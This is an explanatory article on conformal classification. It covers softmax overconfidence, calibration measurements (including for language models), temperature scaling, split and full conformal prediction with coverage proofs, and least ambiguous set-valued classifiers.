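# Conformal classification: replacing one overconfident label with a set of plausible labels

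## Why one confident label can mislead

Conformal classification is a family of statistical methods that replace a classifier's single answer with a set of plausible ones. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or patient records, into a fixed list of categories, or labels. Most classifiers output exactly one label per input. A conformal classifier outputs a prediction set, which may hold one label, several or none. The user chooses in advance how often the set must contain the true label, for instance 90% of the time. This guarantee holds for any classifier and any distribution of the data, provided that new inputs come from the same source as the labelled examples used to set the method's cutoff.

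The case for such sets starts with how ordinary classifiers arrive at their one label. A neural network computes a raw number, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into positive numbers that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Softmax converts logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for "cat", "fox" and "dog" into 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The classifier usually outputs the label with the largest number, here "cat", and people read the 0.66 as its confidence. The softmax formula does not guarantee that this reading is correct. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, treat softmax outputs as a heuristic that may be "arbitrarily overfit or otherwise untrustworthy".

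### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

A hastily written digit can look like either a 4 or a 9. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, designed their method for ambiguous cases like this, where a standard classifier must still pick one label. Suppose a classifier correctly estimates the probabilities as 0.52 for "4" and 0.48 for "9". If it outputs only the most likely label, "4", it will be wrong on 48% of such digits, and anyone who sees only that label cannot tell how uncertain it is.

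An input that resembles nothing in the training data causes a different kind of trouble, which Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2019), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, trace to Bayes' rule. Softmax outputs estimate p(y|x), the probability of label y given input x, and

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x).

Here p(x|y) is the density of inputs like x among examples of label y, p(y) is how common the label is, and p(x) is how common such inputs are overall. Dividing by p(x) removes the information that x is unusual. For example, suppose labels A and B are equally common, and an input has density 10⁻¹² under A and 10⁻¹⁵ under B. The input is implausible under both labels, yet p(A|x) is about 0.999 because the density is a thousand times higher under A.

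Hechtlinger and colleagues illustrated this with the Iris data, a classic set of flower measurements from three species. They trained two standard classifiers on sepal and petal length. Both drew sensible boundaries where there were flowers, but in the empty regions one assigned nearly all the space to a single species and the other drew an infinite strip, each with probability near one. Hechtlinger and colleagues call this a "hubristic bias". Better probabilities would expose the ambiguous digit, since 0.52 is visibly low, but they would do little for the strange flower, because p(y|x) can be near one there even when computed correctly.

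### Measuring overconfidence

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Overconfidence is the average confidence minus the share of correct answers. Overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel in that difference, so researchers also use the expected calibration error. To compute it, they group predictions into bins by confidence, take the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Guo and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 16.5% for a 110-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 kinds of object.

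*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) has the measurement closest to ordinary labelling for language models. The preregistered study put six question sets to 11 models, including GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the multiple-choice sets, each model had to give a probability for every option, so the options worked like labels. An answer counted as correct when the option with the highest probability was the right one. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%.

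The nine-point gap is an average over very different tests. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where accuracy was 58.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, all but the smallest model were underconfident. The same team also asked the models to guess a person's age at death and give the probability that the guess was within a given number of years of the truth. The team could compare these probabilities with actual ones from US life tables. With the narrowest margin, average confidence was 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. Confidence fell as the task got harder, but by much less than accuracy did.

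Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones vary a good deal. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished four-option questions and computed the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103 and tended to be underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Five of the 15 did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. That alone doesn't prove they were miscalibrated, because a model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. No calibrated model can score above 0.25, however, so Flash-Lite's result does show miscalibration.

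A more recent model showed a far larger gap on a harder task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. On the 87 that survived an audit, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it resolved only 9 (10.3%). These are forecasts of success rather than labels, and choosing problems by their forecasts favours the ones the model overrates. Still, a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, so the order of the forecasts carried information. Conformal methods depend on this kind of information because they use a model's scores to rank candidates and don't take the scores at face value.

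*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer image classifiers, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. They were right more often than their confidence figures implied. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but worse calibrated (a calibration error of 0.094 against 0.038). Users therefore cannot correct for overconfidence by lowering every model's confidence figures by a standard amount.

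### Temperature scaling and its limits

The most popular repair is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax. With T = 2, the cat, fox and dog scores above change from 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 to about 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19. A T below 1 sharpens the scores instead. Practitioners choose the T that makes the true labels most probable on a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) explain in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling never changes the order of the labels, so accuracy stays the same. They trace the idea to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958.

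Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, but it can greatly reduce calibration error. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the error on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and Hekler and colleagues cut ConvNeXt's from 0.094 to 0.016. The improvement depends on new inputs resembling the calibration set. When Hekler and colleagues tested EVA on the most heavily corrupted images, temperature scaling raised its calibration error by 0.034 compared with no correction.

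Models can also be overconfident on ambiguous inputs. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) used two datasets that record human disagreement, one with about 51 human labels per photograph and the other with 100 judgments per item on how one sentence relates to another. Dogah fitted one temperature to single "correct" labels, as is customary, and another to the full spread of human answers. The second temperature was higher in all nine combinations of model and dataset, at 1.26 to 3.48 times the first. The models were small by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger ones, but the cause is general, since a single label per example doesn't record disagreement.

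Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) proved in *Distribution-free binary classification* that, with two labels, temperature scaling cannot guarantee calibration for every model and every data distribution, even as the calibration set grows without limit. The same is true of any recalibration method that fits a smooth formula with a few parameters. Methods that sort scores into a finite number of bins can give this guarantee. Gupta and colleagues contrast the limits of smooth recalibration with prediction sets, for which informative guarantees are available with any model.

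### Adding labels until they reach 90%

One could build a prediction set directly from the softmax scores by adding labels, from most to least probable, until their probabilities total at least 90%. If every probability were right, the set would contain the true label at least 90% of the time.

Now consider a group of inputs that all receive the same four scores, with made-up numbers:

| Label | Stated probability | Share of these inputs with this true label |
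|---|---|---|
| Fox | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cat | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Dog | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Wolf | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The rule stops after "fox" and "cat", whose stated probabilities total 92%, but the set contains the true label for only 75% of these inputs. The top label is perfectly calibrated, so the expected calibration error, which measures only the top label, is zero. A model can therefore have a good calibration score even when its sets miss the true label far too often.

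*Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) calls this rule "naive" and reports that it missed its target on ImageNet. The paper also says that with hundreds of labels, the tiny probabilities far down the list are mostly noise, and adding them up can make the sets very long. An unfamiliar input can instead make the list too short, because a score of 0.999 for label A ends it after one entry.

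Conformal classification corrects the missed target by measuring the softmax cutoff on held-out examples instead of assuming it is 90%. If sets whose softmax probabilities add up to 93% contain the true label for 90% of those examples, then the cutoff to use is 93%, with a small correction for the limited number of examples.

### What the guarantee refers to

Write C(x) for the prediction set, the labels that the method returns for input x. Coverage is the probability that this set contains the true label. The error level, α, is the share of misses that the user accepts, so α = 0.1 means a coverage target of 90%. In symbols, for a new input X with true label Y,

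P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

As in temperature scaling, the calibration set is labelled data held out from training, but conformal methods use it to choose the cutoff for the prediction sets. The name can be confusing because these methods do not calibrate any probabilities.

The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new example is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy it. If a clinic calibrates on scans from one scanner and then switches to a different one, the assumption probably fails, because the new scans can be told apart from the old ones.

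The probability in the formula is an average over calibration sets and new inputs, so it does not guarantee coverage for any particular photograph or patient. It also does not limit the size of the sets. A method that always returned every label would have perfect coverage but be useless, which is why much of the research aims to keep the sets small.

A prediction set also differs from the output of multi-label classification, where several labels can be true at once. For a patient with diabetes and asthma, a multi-label system tries to report both. In the conformal setting, as Sadinle and colleagues stress, each input belongs to exactly one class. A set containing "4" and "9" means the digit is one or the other, but the evidence doesn't show which.

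### Origins

The idea that a classifier need not always commit to one label predates the current success of neural networks. In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer when the evidence is weak, and in 1993 Grycko studied classifiers that return sets. Conformal prediction began in 1998 with *Learning by Transduction* (online since 2013), in which Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik modified Vapnik's support vector machine to give a measure of the evidence for each prediction. Over the next seven years, Vovk, Gammerman and their collaborators developed this into a general theory, including a 2002 version that uses a separate calibration set so that users don't have to retrain the model for every new input. In the 2010s statisticians asked which sets are best among those with the required coverage. Jing Lei answered this for two labels in 2014, Denis and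 Hebiri studied a related two-label guarantee in 2015, and Sadinle and colleagues extended Lei's approach to any number of labels. Sadinle's group treated empty sets as a defect to repair, whereas Hechtlinger and colleagues used them to warn that an input looks unlike anything in the training data.

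## How held-out examples produce a coverage guarantee

Split conformal prediction, introduced in 2002, is the most widely used conformal method. It divides the labelled data into a training set and a calibration set. Users choose a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a label fits an input. A simple choice is 1 − p, where p is the softmax probability of the label. Other scores change the size and shape of the prediction sets but give the same guarantee.

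### Split conformal prediction, step by step

1. Train the classifier on the training part.
2. For each of the n calibration examples, compute the score of its true label.
3. Sort these n scores from smallest to largest. The score in position k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ is the cutoff, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label and return all labels that score no higher than the cutoff.

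Suppose there are 19 calibration examples and α = 0.1. Then k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18. Let the sorted scores, which are made up, be

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.19, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.36, 0.42, 0.47, 0.53, 0.58, 0.66, 0.74, 0.82, 0.93.

The 18th score is 0.82, so a label enters the set if its probability is at least 0.18. A new photograph gets probabilities of 0.55 for "fox", 0.30 for "cat", 0.10 for "dog" and 0.05 for "wolf". The scores are 0.45, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95, so the prediction set contains "fox" and "cat". If the probabilities had been 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the set would have contained only "fox", and if they had been 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20, it would have contained all four labels. The size of the set varies between inputs even though the cutoff is fixed.

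The formula uses n + 1 instead of n because it counts the new example along with the n calibration examples. With 10 calibration examples, the ordinary 90th percentile would be the 9th smallest score, and coverage would be only 9/11, or 82%. The formula picks the 10th smallest, which gives coverage of 10/11, or 91%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a derivation that amounts to counting the new example as a miss in advance. In the earlier example with 19 calibration scores, one score lies above the cutoff. Adding the imagined miss makes two out of 20, which is the 10% that the user accepts.

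This correction can make the cutoff infinite when the calibration set is very small. With eight examples and α = 0.1, the cutoff would be the 9th smallest of eight scores, which does not exist, so the method sets it to infinity and returns every label. A finite cutoff requires at least nine calibration examples for a 90% target and at least 99 for a 99% target.

### Why the rank of the new score is enough

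The calibration scores are S₁, …, Sₙ, and S is the score of the new input with its true label. Nobody can compute S without the true label, but the proof depends only on where S is likely to rank among the calibration scores. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when S is no higher than the cutoff.

Assume for now that no two scores are equal, and sort all n + 1 of them together. By exchangeability, S is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions. It lies at or below the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when it is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. This has probability

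P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k / (n+1) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ / (n+1).

In the example, the probability is 18/20, or exactly 90%. Rounding up can only increase k, and by less than one, which gives a bound on each side:

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the exact value is 901/1,001, or 90.01%.

If scores can tie, the lower bound still holds but the upper one may fail. For example, if every label of every input has the same score, all scores equal the cutoff and the method returns every label. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that ties can raise coverage above the usual upper bound by no more than the probability that the new score equals one of the calibration scores. Users can avoid ties by adding a little random noise to the scores.

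The proof uses exchangeability only to show that S is equally likely to take any position. The examples do not need to be independent. If a hospital draws 20 patients at random from a fixed register without replacement, each draw changes who is left, but the patients' order is still random. But if new inputs are harder than the calibration examples, S will tend to rank near the top and coverage will fall.

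The scoring rule must also be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration examples. If the classifier has trained on them, it will usually fit them better than new inputs, and the cutoff will be too low. The guarantee also fails if a user trains two models and keeps the one with the lower error on the calibration set, an example that Angelopoulos and colleagues set as an exercise. That model may have been chosen because it happened to fit those examples well, an advantage it won't have on the next input. The user should choose between the models using other data.

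The training data can come from a different source than the calibration data. A clinic can use a model developed by hospitals in another country, as long as the clinic's own calibration patients are exchangeable with its future ones.

### What happens with a poor model

The coverage guarantee does not depend on the classifier's accuracy. In *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026) used CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, to identify 100 types of aircraft. Without any training on the aircraft labels, CLIP's top answer was right 24.8% of the time. Its prediction sets still had an average coverage of 90.0%, but they held 18.4 labels on average. The researchers then used half of their labelled photographs to train a classifier on CLIP's image features and the other half for calibration. Accuracy rose to 41.4% and the average set shrank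 to 8.8 labels, while coverage was almost unchanged at 90.1%.

Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even a score made of random noise gives valid coverage. With 1,000 categories and a 90% target, each label would have about a 90% chance of being in the set, whatever the photograph showed, so a typical set would contain about 900 labels.

A score can also be worse than noise. If a programmer mistakenly uses p as the score instead of 1 − p, high-probability labels count as bad fits, and the set leaves out only the labels the classifier is most confident about. Coverage is still at least 90%, but the sets miss the true label on the photographs the classifier recognises best. Checking coverage alone would not reveal the mistake, but checking the set sizes would.

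### How coverage varies with the calibration set

The guarantee averages over calibration sets, but a user normally draws only one, computes one cutoff from it and applies that cutoff to thousands of inputs. If the calibration examples are unusually easy, the cutoff will be too low for all those inputs.

When the examples are independent and the scores have no ties, there is an exact formula for this variation, due to Vladimir Vovk. Replace each score by the share of all possible examples that score no higher. The resulting numbers follow a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and the number for the cutoff is the coverage that the user will get in the long run. That coverage is therefore the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, which follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1:

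coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

If (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number, the mean is exactly 1 − α and the variance is α(1−α)/(n+2). For the 19 examples above, the distribution is Beta(18, 2), with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. About one calibration set in twelve would give a long-run coverage below 80%. With 1,000 examples the distribution is Beta(901, 100), its standard deviation is 0.95 points, and coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 examples sufficient for most purposes. They also computed how many a user needs for coverage to land within a given distance of 90%, with a probability of 90%:

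| Distance from 90% coverage | Calibration examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 22 |
| 5 points | 102 |
| 1 point | 2,491 |
| 0.5 points | 9,812 |
| 0.1 points | 244,390 |

Ten times the precision takes roughly a hundred times as many examples.

Users who want more assurance about their own calibration set can choose a target slightly above the coverage they need. With 1,000 calibration examples and a target of about 91.5%, roughly 95% of calibration sets will give long-run coverage of at least 90%. This stronger guarantee requires the examples to be independent, not just exchangeable.

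Coverage measured on test data also varies because the test set is finite. With 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test examples, the standard deviation of the measured coverage is about 1.3 points, so a single result of 88% doesn't indicate a programming error. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend pooling the two sets, randomly splitting them again many times, and averaging the measured coverage. This takes little computation because the scores don't change.

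### Testing every candidate label

Setting examples aside for calibration leaves fewer to train the classifier. Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, uses every labelled example for both training and calibration. It also adds the new input to the training data, so that the classifier doesn't fit the old examples better than the new one.

The label of the new input is unknown, so the method tries each possible label in turn. To test "fox", it adds the new photograph to the n labelled examples as a fox, trains the classifier on all n + 1, and computes a score for each. "Fox" stays in the set unless the new photograph's score is among the highest. The method then repeats these steps for "cat" and every other label.

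One of these candidates is the true label. When the method tests it, the training data are n + 1 exchangeable examples, all used in the same way to train the classifier. The rank of the new example's score is then uniform, as in the split method, so the same proof applies. The rounds with wrong labels affect only the size of the set.

Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, describe the procedure in terms of hypothesis tests. The p-value of a candidate label y is

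p(y) = (number of the n + 1 scores that are at least as high as the new example's) / (n + 1),

where the count includes the new example itself. The prediction set consists of all labels with p(y) > α. Split conformal prediction is the special case where the scoring rule stays the same for every candidate, so the earlier example with 19 calibration scores can be written this way too:

| Candidate | Score | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value | In the set? |
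|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 0.45 | 7 | 8/20 = 0.40 | Yes |
| Cat | 0.70 | 3 | 4/20 = 0.20 | Yes |
| Dog | 0.90 | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 | No |
| Wolf | 0.95 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | No |

The p-value of 0.40 for "fox" means that eight of the 20 scores are at least as high as the score for "fox", so a photograph of a fox with this score would not be unusual. The p-values are not the probabilities of the labels, so they need not add up to 1, and here they add up to 0.75.

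The test rests on an argument about an unordered "bag" of data. If someone sees all n + 1 examples with their true labels but doesn't know which one is new, then under exchangeability each is equally likely to be the new one. The new example will therefore rarely have one of the few highest scores, so a candidate label that gives it such a score is implausible.

Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, prefer to describe this as a permutation test of whether the whole dataset, including the new example with its candidate label, is exchangeable. Many accounts instead describe it as a test of whether the new label equals y. Textbooks usually require a training procedure that ignores the order of the examples, but a permutation test is valid for any procedure if it compares the data with all (n+1)! of their orderings. With 20 examples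 in total, that is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, whereas a procedure that ignores order reduces the comparison to 20 scores. Order-free training is therefore needed to make the calculation feasible, while the guarantee depends on the data being exchangeable.

The same paper uses classical testing theory to show that any method with guaranteed coverage for every exchangeable distribution must also have that coverage within each bag of examples. This means it can miss on at most a share α of the bag's orderings.

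Full conformal prediction has two drawbacks. It needs a new training run for each candidate label of each new input, which means 1,000 runs to label one ImageNet photograph. It also lacks the Beta formula, so its coverage can depend much more on the particular dataset. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs are continuous, some score always exists that gives zero coverage on all future inputs for nearly a share α of datasets. Average coverage of 90% could then mean almost complete coverage with nine datasets out of ten and none with the tenth. The score in their proof is highly contrived, and ordinary scores may behave well, but the guarantee does not rule out such cases.

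### Cross-validation and its weaker guarantee

Cross-validation is a compromise between training one model and training thousands. The user divides the labelled data into K equal parts, or folds, and trains K models, leaving out a different fold each time. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) develops a version for class labels.

For each candidate label, the procedure compares the new input with each of the n labelled examples. In each comparison, the model trained without the example's fold scores both the example and the new input. The label stays in the set if the new input's score is strictly higher in fewer than (1−α)(n+1) comparisons. With ten folds, this takes ten training runs in total, however many labels and new inputs there are.

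The guaranteed coverage is only about 1 − 2α, or roughly 80% when α is 0.1. The bound is exactly 1 − 2α when each fold holds a single example, and it can be lower by up to 2/√n with larger folds.

The factor of two appears because different matches use different models. In the split and full methods, one model scores every example, producing a single ranking. If ten teams have a fixed ranking and the stronger team always wins, exactly four win six or more matches. With a different model for each match, the results can be circular, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a league of ten in which seven teams win six matches each. For α = 0.4, six wins are enough to exclude a label, so the true label could be missing in up to seven cases out of ten, instead of four.

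Such circular results seem to be rare in practice. In experiments by Romano and colleagues, coverage was typically 1 − α or higher, so they did not halve α. Someone who needs guaranteed 90% coverage would have to set α to 0.05 or slightly less and accept larger sets.

### Full conformal prediction for large image classifiers

Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu made the full method fast enough for ImageNet by testing fewer candidate labels and using less computation for each test.

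A low-compute conformal step first uses CLIP's original scores to discard very unlikely labels, such as "toaster" for a photograph of a husky, at an error level of 0.5%. The full method then tests the remaining labels at an error level of 9.5%. The final set can miss the true label only if either step drops it, so the total error is at most 10%, even though both steps use the same labelled examples.

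One way to avoid repeated training is to leave CLIP's image features unchanged and fit a simple classifier on top, using linear discriminant analysis. This classifier depends only on the average features of each class and the spread around those averages, so a short formula can update it for a new example without refitting. Ordinary training by gradient descent would take an estimated 500 seconds per ImageNet photograph. The fast update took 0.33 seconds, and discarding unlikely labels first cut this to 0.03 seconds.

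They compared the methods on 11 image datasets with between 10 and 1,000 classes, using 16 labelled examples per class on average and repeating the tests with different random samples. The results for a 90% target were:

| Method | Average coverage | Runs with at least 89.5% coverage | Mean set size | Median set size | Sets with one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split, gradient descent | 90.7% | 77.1% | 2.2 | 2.1 | 64.0% |
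| Split, fast classifier | 90.8% | 71.3% | 2.7 | 2.3 | 69.4% |
| Full, all labels tested | 90.1% | 77.6% | 2.2 | 1.8 | 69.3% |
| Full, unlikely labels discarded first | 90.7% | 81.8% | 2.3 | 1.9 | 68.1% |

With the same fast classifier, the full method gives clearly smaller sets than the split method because it doesn't have to divide the data. But the split method needs little enough computation to use gradient descent, which is more accurate for a given amount of data, and this removes most of the difference in mean size. The full method still has steadier coverage and more sets with a single label, but it gives larger sets for difficult images. On ImageNet with a 95% target, the fast full method returned 5.7 labels on average, against 4.2 for the split method with gradient descent.

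To save time, the fast classifier computes one of its stabilising terms from the labelled examples without the new input. It therefore doesn't treat all n + 1 examples alike, and the guarantee is no longer exact. Recomputing everything made almost no difference in the experiments.

The discrepancy was larger when the researchers used only four labelled examples per class. Average coverage over ten of the datasets fell to 88.2% for a 90% target, and exact recomputation raised it only to 88.3%. By the rank proof, such a shortfall cannot occur if the data are exchangeable and the training ignores their order. One of these conditions probably failed, perhaps because of how the examples were sampled, but Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu do not identify the cause.

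## The smallest sets for a required coverage

Any score gives the required coverage, even random noise, so the reason to prefer one score over another is that it produces smaller sets. Sadinle and colleagues measure size by the ambiguity, which is the average number of labels in the prediction set. They look for the classifier that solves

minimise E|C(X)| subject to P(Y ∉ C(X)) ≤ α,

where |C(X)| is the number of labels returned for a random input X, and E denotes the average over inputs.

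They first solve this for someone who knows the true probability p(y|x) of every label for every input. The solution keeps all labels whose probability reaches a cutoff t, which is the same for every input:

C(x) = {y : p(y|x) ≥ t}.

The cutoff is the highest one that still gives coverage of 1 − α. Sadinle and colleagues call this classifier LABEL, for "least ambiguous with bounded error levels". Software packages call it LAC.

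### Why one cutoff is enough

A set-valued classifier can be described as a list of the pairs (x, y) for which the set for input x contains label y. Adding a pair raises the ambiguity by p(x), the share of inputs whose set grows by one label. It raises coverage by p(x) p(y|x), the share of cases with that input and that true label. The coverage gained per unit of ambiguity is therefore p(y|x), so adding pairs in decreasing order of p(y|x) reaches the target coverage with the least ambiguity.

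The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about hypothesis tests. Let S* be the list of all pairs with p(y|x) ≥ t, with coverage of exactly 1 − α, and let S be any other list with at least that coverage. The quantity p(y|x) − t is zero or positive for every pair in S* and negative for every other pair. No list can therefore have a higher total of p(x)(p(y|x) − t) than S*, which means that

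coverage(S*) − t × ambiguity(S*) ≥ coverage(S) − t × ambiguity(S).

Since S has at least as much coverage as S*, it must also have at least as much ambiguity.

Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2016), in *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction*, proved an equivalent result by comparing the real data with a version in which every label is random. A classifier with small sets excludes most random labels. Finding the smallest sets therefore means keeping a share 1 − α of the real labels and as few random ones as possible, which is the kind of problem the lemma was designed for.

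The same rule also follows from penalizing each label returned. In *Set-valued classification*, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2021) assign a penalty of 1 to a miss and λ to each returned label. Returning every label with a probability of at least λ minimizes the expected total penalty. Setting a coverage target therefore sets λ indirectly, which is easier for a user than choosing its value.

### A case with three inputs

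Suppose there are three equally common inputs and two labels, A and B. The label probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) for input 1, (0.6, 0.4) for input 2 and (0.5, 0.5) for input 3. The coverage target is 0.8. Adding pairs from the most probable down gives:

| Pair added | Label probability | Coverage so far | Ambiguity so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, A | 0.9 | 0.300 | 1/3 |
| Input 2, A | 0.6 | 0.500 | 2/3 |
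| Input 3, A | 0.5 | 0.667 | 1 |
| Input 3, B | 0.5 | 0.833 | 4/3 |

The sets contain one, one and two labels. No choice of three pairs has coverage above 0.667, so every fixed rule that meets the target has an ambiguity of at least 4/3.

Coverage exceeds the target because two pairs are tied at the cutoff of 0.5. A randomised rule can avoid this by returning both labels for input 3 only 80% of the time and a single label otherwise. Coverage is then exactly 0.8, and the ambiguity falls to about 1.267. The theorem of Sadinle and colleagues assumes that pairs have zero probability of falling exactly at the cutoff.

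Coverage is very uneven across the three inputs, at 90%, 60% and 100%. The rule left out the second label for input 2 because it would have added less coverage than the second label for input 3. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that minimising set size can give poor results when the only requirement is average coverage. Requiring at least 80% coverage for each input would give sets of one, two and two labels, with an ambiguity of 5/3.

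### One cutoff per class

A single cutoff can also neglect rare classes. Sadinle and colleagues therefore solve a second problem, in which the user sets an error level α_y for each class y and requires

P(Y ∉ C(X) | Y = y) ≤ α_y for every y.

The solution gives each class y its own cutoff t_y, chosen so that the set C(x) = {y : p(y|x) ≥ t_y} contains y for a share 1 − α_y of the inputs whose true label is y. This classifier provably has the lowest possible ambiguity. It also minimises, for all classes at once, the probability that the set contains y when the true label is different.

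To see why, take one class y and write its probability as odds:

p(y|x) / (1 − p(y|x)) = [p(x|y) / p(x|not y)] × [p(y) / (1 − p(y))].

The prior odds of class y are the same for every input, so a cutoff on p(y|x) is also a cutoff on the likelihood ratio p(x|y) / p(x|not y), which compares how common such inputs are inside and outside the class. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, among rules that keep y for the required share of its own class, this cutoff keeps it for as few inputs from other classes as possible.

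The ambiguity is the sum over all classes of

P(y ∈ C(X)) = p(y)(1 − α_y) + (1 − p(y)) P(y ∈ C(X) | Y ≠ y).

The coverage requirement fixes the first term and the cutoff minimizes the second, so the cutoff also minimizes the sum. *Set-valued Classification with Confidence* (Lei, 2016) describes the procedure as a separate hypothesis test for each class, much like the tests that full conformal prediction runs on candidate labels.

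### Using estimated probabilities

In practice, a model has to estimate p(y|x). Using 1 minus the estimated probability as the score, split conformal calibration still ensures the required coverage. For class-specific coverage, the user calibrates a separate cutoff for each class, using only that class's examples.

Minimal size, however, requires the estimates to rank the input–label pairs correctly. Suppose a model reverses the probabilities for input 1 in the toy case, giving A 0.1 and B 0.9. The pair that the model ranks first now adds only 0.033 to coverage. The next four pairs raise coverage to only 0.7, so the cutoff has to fall to 0.1. The classifier then returns both labels for every input, with coverage of 1 and an ambiguity of 2.

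To produce the smallest sets, the least ambiguous classifier must rank labels correctly across inputs as well as within each one. Temperature scaling keeps the order of the labels for a single input, but with three or more labels it can change the order between inputs. Suppose one input has probabilities of 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24, and another has two labels at almost 0.50 and a third near zero. With T = 2, the 0.52 falls to about 0.42, below the two 0.50s, which barely change. Temperature scaling can therefore change which labels the classifier returns, even after recalibration.

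Sadinle and colleagues also studied how quickly the estimated sets approach the ideal ones. They consider the probability that the true label is in one of the two sets but not the other. With a single cutoff, this is very likely to be at most a constant times

ε^γ + K √(log n / n),

where ε bounds the error in the estimated probabilities, K is the number of classes and n is the number of examples. The exponent γ is larger when fewer cases lie near the cutoff, where a small error can change the set. The same bound holds after split conformal calibration.

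The second term vanishes as the data grow, as long as K grows more slowly than √(n / log n). The first can shrink very slowly. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, which estimates p(y|x) from the labels of the most similar examples, the theory gives an ε of order (log n / n)^(1/(2d)) for data with d ≥ 3 dimensions. With ten dimensions, a thousand times as much data reduces this by less than 30%. The theorem is therefore of little use for judging how close a particular image classifier comes to the smallest possible sets.

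### Why some sets are empty

If the target in the toy case is 0.5 instead of 0.8, the classifier can stop after the first two pairs. The cutoff is then 0.6, and input 3 gets no label. An empty set never contains the true label, but it adds nothing to the ambiguity, so the optimal rule uses empty sets where a label would add the least coverage.

Empty sets are unavoidable when the coverage target is below the classifier's accuracy. If the top label is right 97% of the time, sets that always include it have at least 97% coverage, so the only way to bring coverage down to a 90% target is to leave some sets empty. At high targets, empty sets can be very rare. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025) tested the least ambiguous classifier at a 95% target in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, using models with accuracy below 95%, and got empty sets in fewer than 0.01% of cases.

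Hechtlinger and colleagues object that the wrong inputs get empty sets. When all K classes are equally likely, every label has probability 1/K, which is the lowest probability the top label can have. These inputs are therefore the first to get an empty set as the cutoff rises, although a sensible classifier should return every label for them. In the toy case, input 3 goes from two labels to none as soon as the cutoff passes 0.5.

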